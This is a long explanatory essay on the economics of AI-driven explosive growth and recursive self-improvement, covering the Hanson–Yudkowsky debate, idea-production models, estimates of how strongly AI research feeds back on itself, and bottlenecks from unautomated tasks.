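The published probabilities differ in whether they assume that advanced AI arrives. In the main text of his Coefficient Giving report, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He bases this on a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix, he gives his own estimate as about 30%, but says that on a different day it might be 15% or 60%. That estimate allows for the possibility that such AI never arrives, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as conditional on AI arriving. Their own estimate, which does assume that AI can do nearly all work, is "about as likely as not", meaning 33% to 66%.

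Besiroglu was a little more confident in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy. He gave a 65% chance that growth would be at least ten times its past rate for at least a decade, once AI could do the vast majority of human tasks. Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Clancy agrees with Besiroglu about what the equations imply. But economists' models leave out whatever matters little in the conditions being studied, and he doubts that the same omissions are harmless when growth is ten times faster. He also points out that growth stayed steady through a century of automation.

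Most of the disagreement is about whether something outside the models would hold growth back, and there is little besides judgement to settle that. Davidson's 30% also depends on forecasts from 2021 and earlier of when AI would match human workers, so it doesn't account for AI progress since then.

Most earlier models of the loop assumed from the start that machines could easily replace people, but *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does not. In its model, machines and people can begin as complements, but firms automate more tasks as they gather data and capital, until labour hardly matters. Data and capital together produce runaway growth, while either alone produces only finite growth. This makes the loop easier to start than Davidson's account suggests.

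Ord draws attention to the time it takes to go round a feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. Growth can head for infinity at a finite date only if this time keeps shrinking towards zero. He is writing about AI research done by AI, but the mathematics applies more widely. Kremer's simple equations leave out the years it takes to raise a child, and the equations for machine workers leave out the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. If those delays stop shrinking, growth can still be very fast, but it can't follow a hyperbola for long.

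### Turning output into computing power

People are already converting output into computing power on a large scale. According to the International Energy Agency, five technology companies were due to invest about $700 billion in 2026. That is well under 1% of gross world product. If the world saves about a quarter of its output, this investment is less than 3% of its savings.

Suppose half of this spending goes on chips and AI can do everything a person can. At Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 per human-equivalent worker, $350 billion would pay for about 23 million workers a year. That is slightly more than the number of people now doing research and development, but a small addition to a world workforce of more than three billion. This is one reason to expect machine labour to affect research before it affects total output.

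Spending on data centres shows that investors are willing to build them, but the feedback loop also requires AI's work to earn enough to pay for the next round of chips. Advertising profits or borrowed money can start the process but can't keep it accelerating for decades.

### Children and machines

The comparison is strongest in its mathematics. Subsistence ties the number of workers to output in Kremer's farming economy, and saving does so in the AI economy. With either link, the same idea production function and the same condition determine whether growth speeds up. Electricity and computers never created such a link, because nobody could use them to make more workers. Economists therefore have a reason to treat AI differently from earlier general-purpose technologies without claiming that it is a more impressive invention.

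But families don't have children mainly as an investment in future output, whereas building machines requires people to save income they could otherwise spend. The central question of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) is when the income from machines provides enough saving to pay for further automation. In the example above, the economy has to save at least one sixth of its output to replace the machines that wear out. If it saves less, it shrinks, even though machines can do every job.

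People also consume, so when the farming population doubled, there were twice as many people to feed, and a doubling of output needed no new kinds of demand. If AI workers don't count as consumers, the same human population has to find uses for everything they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make explosive growth harder, especially if AI did little for research. They reply that demand has plenty of room to grow, because raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. That seems right for houses, medicine and travel, but it is less clear how quickly people would change the way they live, and 30% growth would require them to do so every few years.

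The largest gap is that machines can't yet replace labour in general. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap one input for another. If it is above one for capital and labour, enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers, and many growth models predict explosive growth. If it is below one, the shortage of workers eventually limits output however many machines there are. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of American estimates that puts the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87.

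In the model from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI pushes wages down only when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds one divided by ordinary capital's share of income. If that share is a third, the threshold is three. With an elasticity between one and three, machines could sustain growth by themselves while human wages kept rising.

The American estimates come from decades when machines mostly did one job each and needed people to run them. A model that can learn most office work from examples may be a much closer substitute for a worker, which the old estimates can't rule out. New estimates above one for industries that use a lot of AI would be better evidence that the loop was closing than any amount of spending on chips.

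## Inventions that improve the process of invention

In Kremer's model, a bigger population has more inventors, but each is no better at inventing than before. AI might be different because AI systems can help with the research that produces better ones, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. If every improvement makes the next one easier to find, progress could speed up in a way it never did with farming or industry. Some writers conclude that past growth curves are a poor guide to AI.

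### The part that stayed the same

Yudkowsky made this argument in a June 2008 essay that Hanson and Yudkowsky later reprinted. He treats natural selection and human thought as two ways of searching an enormous number of possible designs for the few that work, and he distinguishes the search process from the designs it finds. Natural selection produced the cat, which is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and reproduction behind it, but cats never improved natural selection. Very little that natural selection produced has improved it. His main exception is sex, which changed how evolution works by mixing the genes of two parents.

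People find new designs much faster than natural selection, which takes millions of years to build something complex from scratch. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Inventions also lead to other inventions, so human progress can accelerate. But people have done all this with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Yudkowsky thinks writing and science changed the brain only superficially. For example, whoever discovered Bayes's theorem, the rule for how much evidence should change a belief, couldn't rewire their own brain to follow it.

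A machine that could rewrite its own design would have no fixed part like this. Suppose an engineer finds ten ways a year to improve a machine, for a total of 50 after five years and 90 after nine. If the machine does the engineer's job instead, and each improvement makes it 1% faster at finding the next, it will have found about 69 improvements after five years and about 227 after nine. The calculated number of improvements becomes infinite just after the tenth year.

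That example assumes that improvements don't get harder to find. Yudkowsky doubts that they get exponentially harder, because natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and each step towards human intelligence doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. This is weak evidence, since nobody can measure how much cleverer each ancestor was than the one before. Economists who have measured research in modern industries find that ideas do get harder to find. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine too weak to understand itself would gain nothing from being able to redesign itself, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being allowed to redesign its own brain.

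He thought Hanson's graph of output over time covered only a period when the searcher stayed the same. He would still use it to predict the effects of a smaller change. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy's doubling time would fall to about seven years. But he saw no reason why a machine that redesigns itself and thinks millions of times faster than people should be limited to doubling the economy every month.

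The rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century is a partial precedent for those drugs. The psychologist James Flynn showed that average scores rose by about three points a decade in many rich countries. Growth in income per person in the leading economies nevertheless stayed near 2% a year. The comparison is loose because Flynn doubted that people had become that much more intelligent.

### Hanson's reply

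Hanson replied the same day in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*. He first explained that his forecast averaged over whatever the next big innovation might be, and that he didn't expect drugs and self-improving machines to have the same effect. He then turned Yudkowsky's argument into a ranking that he could compare with history:

| Kind of change | Examples | Expected rise in growth |
|---|---|---|
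| A new process of search | Natural selection, human culture, self-redesigning AI | Largest |
| An improvement to an existing process | Cells, sex, writing, science | Much smaller |
| An invention that opens the way to others | Hanson gives none, but farming would fit | Smaller still |

Human growth jumped with farming and industry, by factors about as large as the one Hanson gives for the arrival of humans. If this ranking were right, the largest jump would have come when culture began, followed by smaller ones with writing and the scientific method.

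He also denied that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking caused industry. He granted that writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but it came thousands of years later, which makes his case stronger.

His second test used the fossil record. One list of its most dramatic events consists of the first cells, thread-like bacteria, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and many-celled animals, which appeared between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago. He counted perhaps two of these five events as improvements to the process of evolution, and judged the start of human culture far less noticeable than any of them. But human culture has had very little time to leave fossils. One reader also pointed out a noticeable trace, the disappearance of large animals from North America at roughly the time people arrived there.

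The evidence from farming and industry is better. But Hanson's figure for the arrival of humans uses animal brains as its baseline, so it can't show that human culture mattered no more than farming did.

More importantly, Hanson's own theory implies that changes to the process of invention mattered a great deal. It credits industry to networks of specialists, which are themselves an improvement in how people invent. He has good reasons to reject writing and scientific thinking as the causes, but his reply doesn't show that such changes in general were unimportant.

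For AI, Hanson concludes that being able to change your own design is different from knowing which changes would help. In a later blog post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he grants that machines able to redesign their own minds would be new. But dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, and growth has jumped only three times. He therefore thinks one more influence is unlikely to cause a jump unless the economics of growth gives a special reason to expect it. Economists have such a reason, because if machines could replace workers, savings could be used to increase the supply of labour. This argument does not depend on the machines redesigning themselves.

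### Whether output is the right measure

Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't been thinking about farming. When he did consider it, he described it as a technique that let the same land support about a hundred times as many people, who were worse fed than foragers. More people meant more brains looking for improvements. Surplus crops then sustained governments, cities and specialists, and people in cities invented writing. On this account, farming did affect the process of invention, by adding inventors and giving some of them time to specialize.

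Yudkowsky's main answer, in a post that November, was that output is a poor measure of how well a search is going. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It can replace the old kind, but the supply of rabbits is limited, so the total number of wolves falls. Similarly, a better weapon may be an advance in design that leaves fewer people alive. He would rather measure how fast better designs replace worse ones.

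He thinks the speed of progress depends on how many good designs are close to existing ones, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the searcher uses them. A single lucky discovery can therefore produce a huge advance by opening up many others, even if the method of searching stays the same. Yudkowsky said he had never meant that every jump in growth needs a better method, only that if progress could accelerate this much without one, it should accelerate far more with a machine that improves itself.

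In a later discussion of Hanson's post, a reader suggested that the deeper an improvement to the process of invention, the longer it takes to affect economic output. That may be true of writing, but the suggestion has the same weakness as Hall's long delays between inventions and jumps in growth.

Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data to have grounds for confidence. He also asked why anyone should expect a future improvement in the process of invention to speed up growth if past ones hadn't. Yudkowsky answered that he used his theory only for easy questions, just as a biologist who can't predict how fast rabbits will evolve can still be sure that nobody will find fossil rabbits in rocks older than the first animals.

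But biologists are sure about the rabbits because evolution has passed thousands of other tests, whereas Yudkowsky's theory had passed hardly any. He later partly addressed this objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He proposed that each side write down how much further improvement it expects from a given investment in thinking, so that historical evidence could prove those predictions wrong.

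Yudkowsky's wolf example shows that growth in output can miss real improvements in a search, but if that rules out past output as evidence against his theory, he can't cite it as support either. The case for a self-improving machine then has to rest on evidence about the machine itself and about whether earlier inventions lacked the kind of feedback he describes.

### Older methods of inventing

Inventions that help people make other inventions existed long before AI. In *Science and the Modern World* (1925), the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of the nineteenth century.

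Language is probably the oldest example. It lets people explain a technique to someone who has never seen it, and people can improve language itself by adding numbers and technical terms. But a child still takes years to learn to talk, however good the vocabulary becomes. The date when people began to speak is uncertain by hundreds of thousands of years, so we can't check whether growth rose at the same time.

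The scientific method has a stronger claim to have improved the process of invention. Scientists build instruments, use them to make discoveries, and use the discoveries to build better instruments. But each new scientist still needs about twenty years of education, and no known training reliably turns an ordinary student into an Einstein.

Industrial laboratories made invention a routine job in the late nineteenth century, when German dye companies and Thomas Edison hired teams of inventors. In 1947, physicists at Bell Labs invented the transistor, and engineers later used computers built from transistors to design better ones. This was a feedback loop, but companies expanded research mostly by hiring more people, and American economic growth stayed near 2% a year.

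The economist Zvi Griliches (1957) described a narrower case in *Hybrid Corn*. Breeders fertilize corn with its own pollen for several generations, which produces uniform but feeble plants, then cross two such lines to get unusually vigorous seed. A hybrid that did well in Iowa could do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Hybrid corn reached the South years after the Midwest, largely because seed companies started where they expected the most profit. American corn yields, which had been flat for decades, have risen several-fold since, with help from fertilizer and machinery. Better harvests contributed to further breeding mainly by giving seed companies more money to spend on the next hybrid, and didn't make anyone better at breeding corn.

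### Computers that help design computers

Of all the older examples, computers come closest to recursive self-improvement, because engineers use each generation to design the next. The computer scientist Douglas Engelbart tried to exploit this. In 1962 he proposed computer tools that a team would use to build better tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson finds it hard to imagine a better chance for tools to improve themselves rapidly. Yet Engelbart's team didn't become dramatically more productive, even at making tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

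Yudkowsky's explanation is that the feedback was too weak. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he compares it to investing. Someone who buys $100 of bonds every year is technically reinvesting, but if they were given $10,000, they would still buy only $100 of bonds, and their income would hardly grow faster. Someone who invests half of any money they find would become steadily richer. So one can test the strength of a feedback loop by adding a lot of what it produces and seeing how much faster it then produces more.

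He applied this test to the chip maker Intel. He guessed that if its engineers had had computers from 2018 in 2008, sealed so that they could not learn how the machines worked, chips would have improved only slightly faster. He also guessed that forcing the engineers to use computers from 1998 would have slowed them only slightly, with chip power doubling perhaps every nineteen months instead of every eighteen.

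A reader objected that engineers could not have simulated a modern chip on a 1998 computer. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could have connected many old computers, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. *The Curve of Capability*, a 2010 blog post, supports the reader's objection with the claim that designing each generation of computers in the same amount of time takes twice as much computing power as designing the last.

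Yudkowsky could be wrong about the effect of giving engineers older computers but still be right about the effect of giving them faster ones. If each generation of chips is twice as hard to design as the last, engineers need much better computers just to keep up, and losing those computers would hurt badly. Even faster computers might still help little, because the engineers would have to think of the designs and would think no faster than before. Computers can therefore be essential to progress in chips without making it accelerate.

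Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were software running on Intel's chips, with robots fast enough to keep up with them. If the first doubling in chip speed took eighteen months, the next would take nine, because the engineers would be thinking twice as fast, and the one after that would take four and a half. This is the same kind of hyperbolic growth as in Kremer's model of population. Even if chips stopped improving for what felt like ten years to engineers running 64 times as fast as people, the delay would last only about eight weeks for everyone else.

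He didn't think this would happen and used it only to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. In the comments, Hanson objected that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include, and that factors that reinforce one another don't always produce accelerating growth.

### Partial and complete feedback

Economists compared AI with hybrid corn before AI systems could do much research by themselves. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018), Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern distinguish AI that does existing jobs, such as controlling a factory robot, from AI that helps people discover things. They argue that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, could be a method of invention that works in many fields, whereas the method Griliches studied produced only corn. Looking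 at scientific papers and patents since 1990, they found that research on machine learning grew rapidly after about 2009 and spread well beyond computer science.

Their evidence shows that scientists were interested in the method, but not that it helped them make discoveries faster. In most of the work covered, people still chose the question and used a neural network to predict or classify something. AI used this way would aid research as the microscope and the research laboratory did, though across an unusually broad range of fields, and neither of those inventions brought a new growth mode.

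AI could differ from corn breeding because the fields in which it can be a method of invention include AI research itself. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if "recursive self-improvement" just means that a technology contributes to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. For example, a blacksmith can use a hammer to make a better hammer. In this loose sense, some earlier technologies shared AI's feedback.

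The claim is much stronger for feedback that has no slow human step. Suppose half of the eighteen months it takes to double a chip's speed goes on human thinking and half on computing. After one doubling, the computing takes half as long, so the next doubling takes thirteen and a half months. The one after that takes eleven and a quarter. The human thinking still takes nine months however fast the chips become, so progress levels off at twice its initial speed. Yudkowsky's imaginary engineers don't have this limit, because their thinking speeds up too.

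In the farming economy, the feedback loop between population and ideas was nearly complete. But each generation had to grow up before it could contribute ideas, and it thought no faster than the one before. A loop in which AI systems did the research themselves would avoid both delays, although it might still have to wait for experiments or new chips.

Complete feedback doesn't guarantee that progress will keep speeding up, because ideas may get harder to find more quickly than AI systems get better at finding them. Cunningham and colleagues measure this by how much faster new improvements arrive when AI software becomes 1% more efficient. If they arrive more than 1% faster, progress keeps speeding up even without more researchers or computing power. Better software can make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it can also change how well AI systems do the research.

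Suppose the direct effect is 0.3%, 1% more efficient software makes AI systems 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability speeds up research by 1.2%. The effect through the AI systems is then 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.6%, for a total of 0.9%, and progress gradually slows. If each 1% of capability speeds up research by 1.6% instead, the total is 1.1%, and progress accelerates. If people still do part of the work, the total could also be above 1% for a while, until their part holds back the rest. By a rough estimate in the same paper, AI's feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

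Companies might also keep employing researchers after AI can do their work. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if companies still employ people because of regulation or because they are slow to change. Counting the researchers at an AI company therefore won't show whether the feedback is complete. Applying Yudkowsky's test for Intel to the company would be more informative. The company would receive an AI model from several years in the future, with no information about how it works, and the test would measure how much faster its research went with the same staff and chips.

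## AI research done by AI

Nobody has a model from the future to lend an AI company, so economists estimate the strength of the feedback from equations and from what the companies disclose. They start from the idea production function, Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β). In Kremer's farming economy, the researchers L were people. Ord works out what happens if AI systems do all the research. A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a chip, and C for the computing power available. The amount of AI labour is

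L = C · A

so software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the idea production function gives

Ȧ = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δC^λA^(λ−β). If computing power stays fixed, this rate rises as the software improves only when λ is greater than β. In that case, the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

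In Kremer's model, doubling farmers' knowledge more than doubled their number, so the loop needed λ/β to be above only about a third. With fixed computing power, doubling efficiency only doubles the number of AI researchers, so λ/β has to be above one. The estimate for the American economy, 0.32, is far below one. The ratio seems to be higher for software research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, a range that includes the threshold.

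Ord's condition is a special case of the one that Cunningham and colleagues use. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback loop and add the results across the loops, and the total must be more than one for progress to speed up. In Ord's formula, the direct effect of better software is 1−β and the effect through AI researchers is λ. If these are 0.4 and 0.5, the total is 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If λ is 0.7 instead, the total is 1.1, and progress speeds up.

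The slowing and accelerating cases look almost alike at first. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the second takes about 13 months in the slowing case and about 11 in the accelerating one. The gap widens over later doublings, and a thousandfold improvement takes nearly 14 years in the slowing case but seven and a half in the accelerating one. Telling the two apart early would require much better measurements than AI companies publish.

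The elasticities can also change over time. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process almost free, the total cost falls by at most half. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making existing software run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

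### The time each cycle takes

In the accelerating example, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 15 years. Ord argues that such infinities come partly from writing the mathematical model as a smooth curve. In practice, AI improves in steps, because a company has to design, train and deploy an AI model before that model can help to build the next one. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, however large, so the total is also finite.

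Growth may not reach infinity in a finite time even if the cycles keep getting shorter. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, their length shrinks towards zero, but the total time still grows without limit. Four cycles take about two years, and 31 take about four. If each cycle instead takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per cycle adds up to infinity in that time. Whether growth reaches infinity therefore depends mainly on how fast the cycle time shrinks, and very little on how much each cycle achieves.

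Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If that pattern continued for a year, the measure would rise about 310-fold and its growth rate would still be climbing. He thinks this kind of growth is the more likely outcome, because some parts of AI development are hard to speed up. An AI agent can rewrite the tools it uses in seconds, but designing a better way to train models takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The faster processes soon run out of improvements if the slower ones don't keep up.

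Ord sketches a plausible course for such an episode. Progress starts at the steady rate that human researchers can sustain. It speeds up as AI takes over the work and the cycles shorten, settles at a much faster steady rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Up to that last stage, it resembles a growth-mode transition, but within a single field. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, Ord notes, the field would make a decade of progress every year.

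### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition to find out whether the feedback is already strong enough. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. In their figures, research inputs and the efficiency of AI software have each roughly tripled every year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or staff, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research as a whole roughly 15% more productive.

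The estimated actual gain in productivity is about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. The estimate treats this as a fourfold gain compounded over the 16 points.

This calculation is very rough. The engineers were judging their own productivity, in a survey that Anthropic published with a different model, and Cunningham and colleagues think they very probably overstated it. Technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would lower the estimate to between 2% and 4% a point. But the effect may have risen over the 16 points, and the average wouldn't show it. If the first eight points brought 4% each, the last eight must have brought about 14% each, almost enough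 to meet the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. In one of the cited studies, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate exceeds. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again, and there are signs of that too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

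New information from Anthropic suggests that efficiency has grown quickly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart showing the company's models making less error in predicting text over time. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations and that people often guess too high. If so, outside estimates probably credited computing power with some gains that came from better methods, which would lower the threshold.

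Computing power could still limit AI research, because researchers need it for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. A company could therefore train its best models with relatively little computing power and still need a growing supply of chips for the experiments that show how to train them.

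### More researchers and better ones

Ord notes that his formula describes AI researchers growing in number but not in ability. Standard models treat number and ability as interchangeable, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

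Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but the research is still delayed by the tasks that people have to do. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

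Efficiency gains in AI software are only just large enough to sustain themselves. Each year, AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient, while research labour has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling. Tadepalli expresses this as a return of 1.07, where anything above one is enough.

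The return for capability is 3.45, but the method needs more assumptions. It relies on the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli combined the growth of this horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and calculated that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

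The method assumes that longer tasks are always harder for AI. A researcher might take ten minutes to see that a project isn't worth doing and ten hours to write the code for it, but judging the project may be harder for AI than writing the code. Anthropic collected better data for *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each, but published only the totals.

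Tadepalli then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli notes that this result depends on the ranges chosen, so it isn't a 49% chance of runaway progress. The finding that efficiency has the lower of the two returns is more robust, since it held in 80% of the draws.

Researchers also disagree most about efficiency. Estimates of its annual growth range from 9% to more than threefold. The lowest comes from a study that retrained older kinds of model to measure what each innovation had contributed. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but all except a 2.6-fold gain depended on models getting larger. If that is right, progress could slow sharply once computing power stops growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for methods suited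 to large models because they expected to build large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

Tadepalli's model also omits experiments, which may be the most serious gap. An AI researcher needs chips to test its ideas, just as a plant breeder needs a field to test new varieties.

### Skill and judgement

AI does well at research problems where results can be clearly scored. In AI companies' own tests, which Cunningham and colleagues summarize, recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem. But the models solve few complex debugging problems.

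The evidence on how well AI chooses what to work on is mixed. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses both in AI's sense of which ideas are worth pursuing and in how it carries them out. The ratings are weaker evidence, because a highly rated idea can still fail when someone tries it.

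Cunningham and colleagues think AI agents might keep raising benchmark scores but still be poor at making major breakthroughs, such as discovering how models can learn efficiently in new environments. They add that agents working alone to improve an algorithm may soon reach diminishing returns.

Cunningham and colleagues report contrary evidence from an Anthropic comparison, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's models. Decisions within a running project may be easier than choosing the project, because earlier results help in deciding what to try next. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, if AI can make the many small decisions in a project and people only have to choose the projects, a few people could direct a great deal of research.

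AI progress has recently sped up, as it would if the feedback were getting stronger. METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a figure of 1.9 times on one index and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other analyses. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

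OpenAI's figures show a sharper change. The company measures how well its models predict text from its own code after pretraining, the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But this measure covers only pretraining and only one company's code.

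AI progress can speed up without becoming self-sustaining. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without more staff or chips, and leading AI companies have been adding both quickly. Progress has also sped up before, when AI was doing little AI research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to models that reason step by step. This suggests that one good idea can nearly double the pace by itself.

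### From AI research to the economy

The analysis so far has held computing power fixed, but a successful AI company can buy more. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add an economic loop in which higher output pays for further research. They also include the effects of progress in one field on research in another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Software research can therefore contribute to explosive growth even if it falls short of the threshold by itself.

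In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth reach infinity within six years. Ord's argument implies that growth can't literally become infinite, and six years leaves time for few rounds of building chip factories. The result still holds when some tasks hold back the rest, provided that automation spreads quickly enough, but nobody knows how quickly it will spread outside software.

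Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* drew on mathematical work by two of the same authors to give rough odds that each loop would sustain an acceleration on its own. The odds are about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These are judgements, but their order is informative. Software is the least likely to sustain an acceleration, even though it is the loop that could run fastest. Chip production is the most likely to, but it has to wait for factories and customers.

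Even a fast feedback loop in AI research might do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in other work. The loop can run even if only the narrow capabilities improve. AI could get much better at software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while improving slowly at jobs such as running a building site. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited in the same paper, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

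The economists Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion from growth theory. If machines could do all production work, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically even if people still did the research. Automating research would bring that change sooner but might not produce it alone. So the loop that most resembles the farming economy, in which output buys more workers, matters more for world growth than the loop in which AI improves itself.

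Whether the faster loop speeds up world growth also depends on prices. Suppose AI services make up 1% of world output and the amount sold doubles every year at unchanged prices, while everything else grows at 3%. AI would add about one percentage point to growth in the first year, and after seven years it would be as large as the rest of the economy. Hanson's growth modes begin like this, as a small sector that keeps growing fast until it dominates. But if the price halves each time the amount doubles, AI stays at around 1% of the economy and adds less than a percentage point a year, however long the doubling continues. Computers followed the second pattern, and their share of American income fell even as they improved enormously. AI will follow the first only if people find valuable new uses for it as fast as research makes it cheaper.

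## Bottlenecks from tasks that are not automated

Very fast progress in one part of an economy can leave total growth almost unchanged, because most products need many different tasks, and more of one rarely makes up for too little of another. For example, a builder who gets bricks for free still has to pay for a roof. Economists call a necessary task that improves slowly a weak link, because it limits total output however fast the other tasks improve. Kremer, who built the model of population and ideas, also wrote a model of weak links, the O-ring theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), part of his inspiration was the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber O-rings brittle.

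### Making some tasks free

Economists describe such an economy with a constant-elasticity production function. For two groups of tasks with outputs X and Z, total output is

Y = (X^((σ−1)/σ) + Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is above one for substitutes and below one for complements. If X becomes 1% more expensive relative to Z, buyers cut their use of X relative to Z by about σ per cent. When σ is one half, the formula simplifies to

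1/Y = 1/X + 1/Z

Suppose machines make the tasks in X free, so firms can use unlimited amounts of them. Then 1/X falls to zero and output rises to Z. When σ is one half, X's initial share of income, s, equals Y/X, where Y is initial output. Z therefore equals Y/(1−s), so output grows by a factor of 1/(1−s). If X earned 2% of income, output rises by about 2%. If it earned half, output doubles, and if it earned 90%, output rises tenfold.

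For other elasticities below one, the factor is (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Share of income that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

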